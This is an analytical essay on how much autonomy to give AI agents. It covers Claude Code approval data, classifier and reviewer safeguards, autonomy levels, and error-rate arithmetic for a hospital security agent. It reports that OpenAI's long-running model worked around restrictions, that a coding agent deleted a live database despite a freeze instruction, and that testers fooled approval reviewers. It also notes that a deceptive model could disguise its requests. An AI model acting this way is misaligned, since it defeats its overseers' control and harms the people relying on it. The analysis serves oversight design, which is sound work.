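| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often. Users who approve each step rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse any step they don't want. Once they approve everything in advance, they can stop the agent only by interrupting its work. Experienced users have thus moved from being "in the loop", where they approve each action, to being "on the loop", where they supervise the agent and intervene when needed.

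Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users still actively monitor the agent. But interruptions could rise because more sessions use automatic approval, even if nobody became more watchful. Suppose all sessions have the same number of turns, and users interrupt a quarter of turns when approval is automatic and none when it is manual. With automatic approval in 20 per cent of sessions, they would interrupt 5 per cent of all turns. At 40 per cent, they would interrupt 10 per cent, which is close to what Anthropic found. Comparing new and experienced users within automatically approved sessions would show whether experience makes people more vigilant.

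Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. In about 32 per cent of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had enough help to continue alone. These figures don't measure how many mistakes users failed to notice.

### Experience, selection and better models

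Anthropic's data come from its own product, and the company benefits if people believe they can safely give its agent more freedom. The experienced users were also unusually active. The study appeared five months after the earliest of them signed up, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

People who stay may differ from people who leave. In a group of 100 new users, 20 might always approve automatically and 80 never. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the others do, automatic approval rises from 20 to 40 per cent although nobody has changed their habits. Some selection of this kind is likely. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that novices at a task abandoned 19 per cent of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. People who often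 give up are probably less likely to reach their 750th session, though abandoning a session is not the same as leaving the product.

The agent was improving at the same time. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A user's later sessions would usually have involved a better agent than their first, which is a good reason to supervise it less closely.

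Better models probably don't explain all of the growth in turn length. The longest turns (99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic points out that this growth was smooth, whereas model improvements alone should have produced a jump at each release. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled, so changes in who was using the product also matter.

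The expertise study offers some further support. Claude Code took about 12 actions per prompt for experts at the task and five for novices. A smaller difference remained after the researchers controlled for the month, the model family and the kind of work. However, the study measured expertise in the task, which a person can have on their first day with the agent. To isolate the effect of experience with the tool, Anthropic could follow the same people over time and compare them with newcomers using the same model in the same week.

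The finding may not carry over to security work either. Programmers can test an agent's code and compare it with the old version before releasing it. The hospital's analyst has no comparable test for an isolation, so she has fewer chances to catch a mistake once she stops approving each step.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from having to approve too many requests. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that it appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch and that users approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

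Users may approve almost every permission request and still be reading them all. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a careful user who makes no mistakes will approve 99.9 per cent of them. Users did reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they were evidently willing to refuse in other circumstances. A plan sets out the whole approach and is easy to discuss, while a permission prompt may show one technical command in the middle of a task.

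In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, which replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. About 17 per cent refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more prompts.

The testers may have been less careful than programmers working on their own projects, because a mistake in the artificial test environment could not damage anything of theirs. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start. Even so, 13.6 per cent is low enough to cast serious doubt on approval prompts as a safeguard.

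Many users had also found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The default still required the user's approval, but many people found this so inconvenient that they removed the check altogether.

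### How developers redesigned the permissions

The first remedy was to ask users for permission less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) introduced a sandbox that limits which files Claude Code can change and which servers it can contact. Within those limits, Claude Code can run commands without asking. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's own use.

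Some useful actions still fall outside a sandbox, and in 2026 developers began using a second model to decide whether to allow them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which the agent can read files and edit those in the current project without further checks, while a separate classifier model decides whether to allow riskier actions.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore cannot use its explanations to get an action approved, and hostile text in a web page cannot reach the classifier through tool results. This resembles Dykstra's proposal to keep the evidence for judging an agent out of that agent's control. But without the explanations and tool results, the classifier sometimes cannot tell whether the agent has picked the right target.

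A quick first check is tuned to block too much rather than too little, and a slower second check reviews whatever the first flags. In Anthropic's tests, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. Adding the second reduced this to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission.

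When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it must check with the user. Auto mode can therefore reduce the agent's autonomy during a task even if no one has noticed a problem.

OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox and its limits stay the same, but a separate agent, instead of the user, reviews requests to go beyond them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. In the seven cases it refused, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times,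 compared with 720 stops under manual approval.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands. The reviewer also never sees what Codex does inside the sandbox, and a model that deliberately hid its intentions could write a harmless-looking request. They do not present the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. It had tested the classifier on the same dangerous commands as the paid testers, and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89 per cent), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, but it would have meant asking the person every time.

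Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because people chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

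These redesigns leave users with fewer but harder decisions. A person who answers three questions in 10,000 actions has time to consider each one, but may have little idea what the agent has been doing. Anthropic warns that relying on users to watch and step in can also fail, since they must be technical and attentive enough to notice when an agent is going wrong. This becomes harder as agents write more complex commands or work in groups. Logs can help users catch up on what an agent has done. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes exporting the user's prompts, approval decisions and tool results, because ordinary security logs mostly record what happened, not why.

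### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to work without its user. They name their five levels after the user's role, and each level gives the user a different kind of control.

| Level and role | What the agent does | Control the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps when asked, while the user plans and directs the work | Command of the whole task, including whether to accept any suggestion |
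| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Ways to edit the plan, divide tasks and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks for knowledge and preferences | Ways to comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4. Approver | Works alone unless it is stuck or needs consent for an important action | A way to specify in advance which actions need approval, then approve or refuse them |
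| 5. Observer | Plans and does everything | Activity logs and an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every step, and a weak one can work alone on a simple task. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five roles to help companies that build agents sort them by risk.

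The roles make it easier to see which controls a change would remove. The hospital's third-year analyst can stop a single isolation or halt them all. If the hospital made her an observer, she could only halt them all, which during an attack would leave every other machine unprotected. An experienced Claude Code user also has more control than an observer, because they can interrupt the agent, correct it and let it continue. They may resemble a consultant, except that they often step in without waiting for the agent to ask.

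Feng and colleagues ask, but do not answer, how designers can keep people from approving requests without thinking. The paid testers show how serious that problem can be. An interface for approvers therefore needs to check that they are paying attention, which it could do by placing a harmless test request among the real ones.

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, in which an independent body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, given its model, tools and operating environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. This would help with the problem of agents keeping permissions they earned before an update. Feng and colleagues suggest quicker renewal for minor updates, but someone would have to decide which updates are minor, and CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 rules would probably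 have been classed as minor.

### OpenAI's pause and return

An organisation can also withdraw autonomy and restore it after changing how it supervises the agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did this with a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside OpenAI, the model sometimes worked around restrictions to finish its tasks, and OpenAI paused access to it.

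The existing controls mostly checked one action at a time, which is not enough when a series of individually acceptable actions leads to an unacceptable result. For example, the hospital's agent might isolate each of a ward's ten computers for a good reason, yet leave the ward with none to use. An analyst who approved the isolations one by one might not notice the problem until the last.

OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instructions or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can resume the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect, including the model's actions and the monitor's interventions. Alerts would be of little use if users had to reconstruct hours of work from raw logs before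 responding.

The company also trained this model to retain instructions during long tasks, because it had found that its models became worse at this as tasks went on. It turned the incidents into new evaluations, and reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replays were imperfect because the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour and OpenAI could not recreate every situation exactly.

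Replaying old incidents also cannot show how well the safeguards handle new ones. Hawley's team had a similar concern about training Patriot crews only on the accidents of 2003. Anthropic had a stronger test for auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic examples of successful attacks to help it improve the classifier, then tested the new version on attacks Apollo had withheld. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those that the old one had caught.

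OpenAI restored only limited access and kept monitoring the model. By 20 July, the company had seen no serious attempts to get around the new safeguards. This is encouraging, but a few weeks of restricted use is a short track record for a model meant to work on its own for days or weeks.

OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less often. This should make people less likely to start dismissing the monitor's alerts as they had dismissed permission prompts. But each adjustment could let through something the earlier version would have caught, so OpenAI would need to repeat the replays, and preferably add new cases, every time it relaxed the monitor.

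## How much experience justifies more autonomy

After OpenAI restored limited access to its long-running model, a few weeks passed without a serious incident. How reassuring that is depends on how rare mistakes have to be. A hospital faces the same question when it decides whether its agent may isolate machines without asking, and simple arithmetic answers much of it.

### What an error-free record shows

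Suppose the agent has recommended n isolations, the analyst has checked every one, and all were right. Let p be the agent's error rate, the share of its isolations that would be wrong in the long run. If the isolations are independent, the chance that all n are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The agent may simply have been lucky. To allow for luck, the hospital can look for the error rate at which such a run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

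(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate were higher, a run this long without an error would occur less than one time in twenty. The probability that the agent's rate is below the limit also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95 per cent.

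| Claim about the error rate | Error-free isolations needed | Time at 20 isolations a week |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 30 | 10 days |
| Below 1% | 300 | 15 weeks |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Almost 3 years |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 29 years |

A single error raises the upper limit on the agent's error rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of isolations. With one error in 300 isolations, the limit is therefore about 1.6 per cent. To bring it back below 1 per cent, the agent would need about 470 isolations in total, with no further errors.

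A vendor can collect evidence much faster than one customer can. A thousand hospitals with 20 isolations a week each would produce 30,000 in less than two weeks, though the pooled record is weaker evidence about one hospital's unusual machines.

### What weakens a record

The formula treats each isolation as a separate trial, but isolations often come in batches. If the 300 came from 15 outbreaks of 20 machines each, and the agent was either right or wrong about each outbreak as a whole, the hospital has only 15 trials. The upper limit is then about 18 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

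An update can change the agent's error rate, so strictly the count should restart from zero after each one. If the vendor updates the agent every month, each version makes only about 87 isolations, which is too few to show that its error rate is below about 3.4 per cent, however many years the hospital has used the product. Restarting from zero is too strict for an update that only moves a button, but an update that looks routine can still be faulty, as CrowdStrike's 2024 rules were. Running past incidents through the new version quickly restores part of the record, but only for situations the hospital has already met.

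New conditions also make an agent's record weaker evidence. Suppose the agent has correctly isolated 3,000 machines, including 2,970 office computers and 30 scanners. The whole record supports an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for that mix of machines, but the scanner record alone supports only a rate below 1 in 10. If the hospital then opens a radiology wing, the scanner rate matters more. Patriot's 1991 record was similarly limited, since it came from Scuds and was little evidence about aircraft.

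Approvals given without thought are not evidence that the agent was right. If reviewers notice only a share d of the agent's mistakes, the limit becomes 3/(d × n), so 300 apparently correct isolations with d = 0.5 support "below 2 per cent" instead of "below 1 per cent". The hospital can estimate d by planting mistakes and counting how many the analysts catch. Ghanem (2026) recommends this test in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on security work done by AI models, and also suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the agent with how often it is wrong. If an agent is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the chance that 100 recommendations in a row are all correct is about 0.6 per cent, so an analyst who has approved the last 100 has almost certainly approved a mistake.

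A second AI model can do the checking, but it may miss the same things as the first. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the rate at which the checker misses the agent's own mistakes by the rate at which it misses mistakes planted independently. Suppose a checking model misses 10 per cent of planted mistakes and 40 per cent of the agent's own. The ratio is 4, and the checker catches 60 per cent of the agent's mistakes (d = 0.6), not the 90 per cent the planted test suggested. Ghanem argues that buying the checker from another vendor doesn't guarantee independence, because vendors train on much of the same public data. He also cites research that found models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. He reports no experiment of his own, and his claim that models fail together across building, defending and testing software is a hypothesis.

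Attackers distort the calculation more than anything else. An error rate is measured over whatever events occur, and an attacker can choose those events. Suppose the agent misjudges one odd pattern of network traffic that turns up once in 10,000 ordinary cases, so its record looks excellent. An attacker who discovers the pattern can produce it every time, pushing the agent's error rate during the attack close to 100 per cent. A longer record of ordinary nights would not have helped. Better evidence comes from paying skilled people to fool the agent and recording how long they take. The hospital should also keep its planted tests secret and change them regularly, as Ghanem advises, because an attacker who knows them can work around them.

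Some organisations may not be collecting a record. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials from ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common this is, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

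### When the agent should act without asking

An error rate alone can't settle the agent's permissions, because the hospital also has to know what mistakes and delays cost. Four quantities are enough for a simple rule:

- q is the chance that an alert is real.
- D is the loss from waiting for approval when the alert is real.
- c is the cost of isolating a healthy machine.
- h is the share of false alarms that the reviewer catches.

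If the agent acts at once, the hospital loses money only when the alert is false. The expected cost is (1 − q) × c.

If the agent asks first, the hospital loses D whenever the alert is real. It also loses c for each false alarm that the reviewer lets through. The expected loss is q × D + (1 − q) × (1 − h) × c.

Acting is better when the first cost is lower than the second. Subtracting what the two have in common leaves this condition:

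q × D > (1 − q) × c × h

The left side is the expected loss from waiting, and the right side is the loss the reviewer is expected to prevent by catching false alarms. The agent should act without approval when the left side is larger.

Suppose 95 per cent of alerts are real and a false isolation costs $50,000. The table gives the expected cost per alert in three situations.

| Situation | D | h | Cost of acting at once | Cost of asking first | Better choice |
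|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review is slow and careful | $20,000 | 1 | $2,500 | $19,000 | Act |
| A better interface makes careful review fast | $1,500 | 1 | $2,500 | $1,425 | Ask |
| Review is fast, but reviewers miss half the false alarms | $1,500 | 0.5 | $2,500 | $2,675 | Act |

A better interface can justify less autonomy. The agent is as good in the second situation as in the first. The only change is that the hospital has given its analysts a screen that lets them decide sooner, so the agent should now ask them in cases where it previously should have acted on its own.

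Other improvements to the interface favour autonomy instead. If the hospital adds a reliable way to reconnect a machine that cuts the cost of a false isolation from $50,000 to $5,000, the right side of the condition falls to $250. The agent should then act by itself even though review is fast. A hospital that plans to improve its interface should therefore work out whether the change will speed up approval, which favours asking, or make isolation easier to undo, which favours acting.

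In the third situation, the agent should act because approval is no longer worth the delay, even though there is no new reason to trust it more. Fast, careful review is still the cheapest arrangement in the table. Getting the reviewers to catch all the false alarms again would save $1,075 per alert compared with letting the agent act.

The rule leaves out the reviewer's time and assumes that reviewers never refuse a real alert. If reviewers wrongly refuse 1 per cent of real alerts, and an attack that nobody stops costs $500,000, the expected loss from asking in the second situation rises from $1,425 to about $6,200, and the agent should act instead. A hospital that objects to putting a price on harm to patients can still use the rule, because only the ratio of c to D affects the choice. In the second situation, the hospital has to judge whether isolating a healthy machine is about 33 times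 as bad as delaying a justified isolation.

### How long a record the rule requires

The hospital does not know q exactly, but it has a record. A cautious hospital whose agent has made no mistakes can assume the worst error rate that its record allows and put 3/n in place of 1 − q. Rearranging the condition then gives the number of error-free isolations needed before the agent may act alone:

n > 3 × (1 + c × h / D)

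If a mistaken isolation does c = $50,000 of harm, waiting loses D = $1,500 and reviewers are careful, this comes to 103 isolations, or about five weeks at 20 a week. With D = $20,000, it is about 11. For the infusion-pump server, where a mistaken isolation might do $5 million of harm, the same $1,500 loss from waiting would require about 10,000 isolations. These would take almost ten years, and isolations of reception computers would not count towards them. The required record therefore grows with the cost of a mistake, unlike in the formula of Mohsin and colleagues, where enough trust could outweigh any risk.

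Careless review does not shorten the hospital's wait if the same reviewers compiled the agent's record. With h = 0.5, the formula gives a requirement of 53 isolations instead of 103. But those reviewers also missed half of the agent's mistakes, and correcting for that doubles the requirement to 106.

These figures apply to ordinary mistakes in familiar conditions. They do not cover an attacker who studies the agent, so the hospital still needs to limit the damage the agent could do if someone fooled it.

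### What published schemes ask for

Most published schemes for granting autonomy don't use numbers like these. Some set limits on what a machine may ever do, some specify when its permissions should change, and others set standards for the interface.

Ghanem gives each kind of action a maximum level of autonomy, on a scale from manual work to acting without supervision. This maximum depends on five features of the action: how much harm a mistake would do, how quickly someone could undo it, whether a competent person has time to review it, whether anything independent of the agent can check it, and whether an attacker can influence it. The agent may rank alerts without supervision. It may block a network address under supervision if the block expires automatically. It may isolate a live machine under supervision only if someone has tested automatic restoration. Otherwise a person has to approve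 each isolation.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of the five features. The cost rule may explain why, since tested restoration lowers c. He also describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to freeze changes. The data could be recovered because the platform had a snapshot.

The two approaches differ on actions that nobody can undo or check independently and that cannot wait for approval. Ghanem would not let the machine take them. The cost rule would permit them whenever the loss from waiting was large enough. The rule gives the better answer if the hospital's estimates are right, but a hospital can easily be wrong by a factor of ten about the loss from disconnecting equipment it has never disconnected. Ghanem's limit protects against that kind of error, but some fast and destructive attacks will succeed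 because of it. His scheme also leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds for "high" and "low", so two hospitals could apply it faithfully and assign different levels to the same action.

Setting a maximum level of autonomy leaves open when the agent should move up or down beneath it. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose that people agree before a search-and-rescue mission which conditions will change a robot's autonomy and who or what will trigger the change. An unreliable drone flying near civilians would drop to a lower level when a person took over or the drone handed back control. A slow rover mapping an empty building might keep full autonomy. The plan would also specify what the robot tells its teammates, including when it must report that it is uncertain.

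Webb and Hunt's triggers depend partly on how much people trust the robot, which software would estimate from signs such as how often they override it. In an experiment with 22 participants, each working with two robots, Webb, Hunt and their colleagues found that changes in trust were associated with how closely a person's movements were synchronised with those of the robot they used most. But trust is a poor trigger for raising autonomy, because an analyst who has stopped reading requests rarely overrides anything. Webb and Hunt recognise that people can trust a robot too much, and suggest reducing this by, for example, warning them when a task may be too difficult for it. A hospital could avoid much of the problem by using triggers that do not depend on trust, such as a count of confirmed mistakes or the loss of a log feed.

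The interface has its most explicit role in a scheme for spacecraft. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) rates an autonomous system on two nine-level scales, one for technical readiness and one for trust. It calls high trust in an unready system over-confidence and low trust in a ready one under-confidence.

The readiness scale includes the operators at every level. At level 3, developers have at least walked through the interface. At level 5, operators can see what the system perceives and how it makes decisions. Level 8 requires tests showing that operators understand the system well enough to direct it. Level 9 requires an interface that meets their needs both in normal operation and when things go wrong, so a system with excellent software but a poor display could not reach it. The scale comes closer than the other schemes to the NATO workshop's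 idea of developing autonomy and interface together.

On the trust scale, the system's performance must be acceptable and understandable first to its designer, then to a tester, and then to an operator. The operator first judges it in a simulator and eventually under conditions known to cause errors. At level 9, the whole community of operators must accept and understand it. Patriot crews in 2003 accepted automatic mode but would probably have failed the requirement to understand it. Hobbs and colleagues do not say how many trials any level requires. Their levels describe how mature a system is, which does not determine how much authority it should have.

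They do suggest ways to build a record before mistakes can do harm. Software can start by only proposing actions, as the hospital's agent did in its first year. NASA introduced AEGIS, which chooses scientific targets for Mars rovers, in similar steps. Two spacecraft can also practise manoeuvring as if they were one kilometre apart while staying 50 kilometres apart. Similarly, the hospital could let its agent practise isolating copies of the hospital's machines on a separate network. This could supply many of the trials that a rare and disruptive action needs, though the copies might lack the faults and odd connections of the real equipment.

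### Retesting after a change

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. Training and procedures must explain what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and the department must review them periodically. If the system's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, the directive also requires testers to check again that the system is safe and works as intended. The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, so it does not cover a network-defence agent, but the same requirements would suit one.

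These requirements come from the version that took effect on 25 January 2023, which may no longer be current. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treated the update as still pending on 24 July. The deadline fell in early September.

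Ghanem is stricter about updates. He wants new measurements whenever the model, its vendor or its fine-tuning changes, and says only a person accountable for the result should decide whether to retrain or replace a model.

Retesting everything is also a burden, and the Pentagon has tried to reduce it for weapons that stop drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports on a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memorandum, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, which amounts to counting both D and c. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials can also grant temporary approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk. The memorandum covers the approval of equipment and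 does not change the rules for using it. Vincent (2026) reported a reissued version on 10 November in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

As with autonomy certificates, someone has to decide which changes are material. The hospital could decide this itself, instead of leaving it to the vendor, by running each new version on a fixed set of past incidents and treating the update as material if any decision to isolate a machine changes. This would let harmless updates through quickly, but it would miss changes that affect only situations outside the set.

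### Raising autonomy slowly and lowering it fast

A common instinct is to give an agent more freedom gradually and take it away at the first sign of trouble, and the statistics partly support this. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its agent is wrong once in 10,000 isolations or once in 100. A correct isolation is very weak evidence because it is nearly as likely at either error rate, whereas a mistake is 100 times as likely at the higher one. It therefore takes about 460 correct isolations to outweigh one mistake.

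People may lose trust in a system after one failure, which is another reason to increase autonomy slowly. Hobbs and colleagues mention a pilot who thought pilots would probably turn off an automated system after one error. In Webb and Hunt's experiment, after the researchers deliberately interrupted communication with the robots, one participant complained, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." An agent that makes a conspicuous mistake in its first week of acting alone may lose its permissions for much longer than the mistake warrants. Staff also need time to learn the interface that a higher level of autonomy requires.

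Extending autonomy slowly can be expensive, however. In the first situation in the cost table, asking costs $16,500 more per alert than acting. At 20 alerts a week, each extra week of asking costs the hospital $330,000. It makes more sense to base the length of each trial on the stakes than to require six months for every new permission, which would be far too long for some actions and possibly too short for the infusion-pump server.

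Lowering autonomy after every mistake also goes too far. Suppose the hospital accepts one mistake in 1,000 isolations, and the agent makes mistakes at exactly that rate. At 20 isolations a week, it will make about one mistake a year. If each mistake sends it back to asking until it has made 300 correct recommendations in a row, it will spend about a quarter of its time asking, although its error rate is acceptable. A better trigger would be two mistakes within a block of 300 isolations. An agent at the acceptable rate would set this off in about 4 per cent of blocks, while one that was ten times worse would do so in about 80 per cent. A single mistake could still lower the level at once if it was very serious or showed that an attacker had learned to fool the agent.

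Attackers may exploit a rule that lowers autonomy automatically. If they know that a few false alarms will make the agent ask for approval again, they can cause those first and start the real attack while thirty requests wait for one analyst. The hospital can limit this by lowering autonomy only for the kind of action and machine involved, whereas the Air Force restricted every Patriot launch after the losses of 2003, including launches against ballistic missiles. The agent can also keep isolating machines temporarily while it waits for permission to do anything longer.

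A defensive agent could lower its own autonomy, as Claude Code does in auto mode. It could do this when it loses a data source, receives an update or reaches its limit of mistakes. It should not raise its autonomy by itself, because its own measurements may be wrong. Ghanem requires that a named person make and record each decision to widen an agent's permissions. The hospital could add an expiry date, so that the wider permission lapses unless someone looks at the record again.

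Reducing the agent's autonomy is safe only if people can still do the work it hands back. Returning decisions mid-attack to an analyst who is out of practice could be more dangerous than leaving those decisions with a flawed agent. The hospital would need to keep the old approval screen working, practise switching back to it on quiet nights, and know whom to call when the queue grows.
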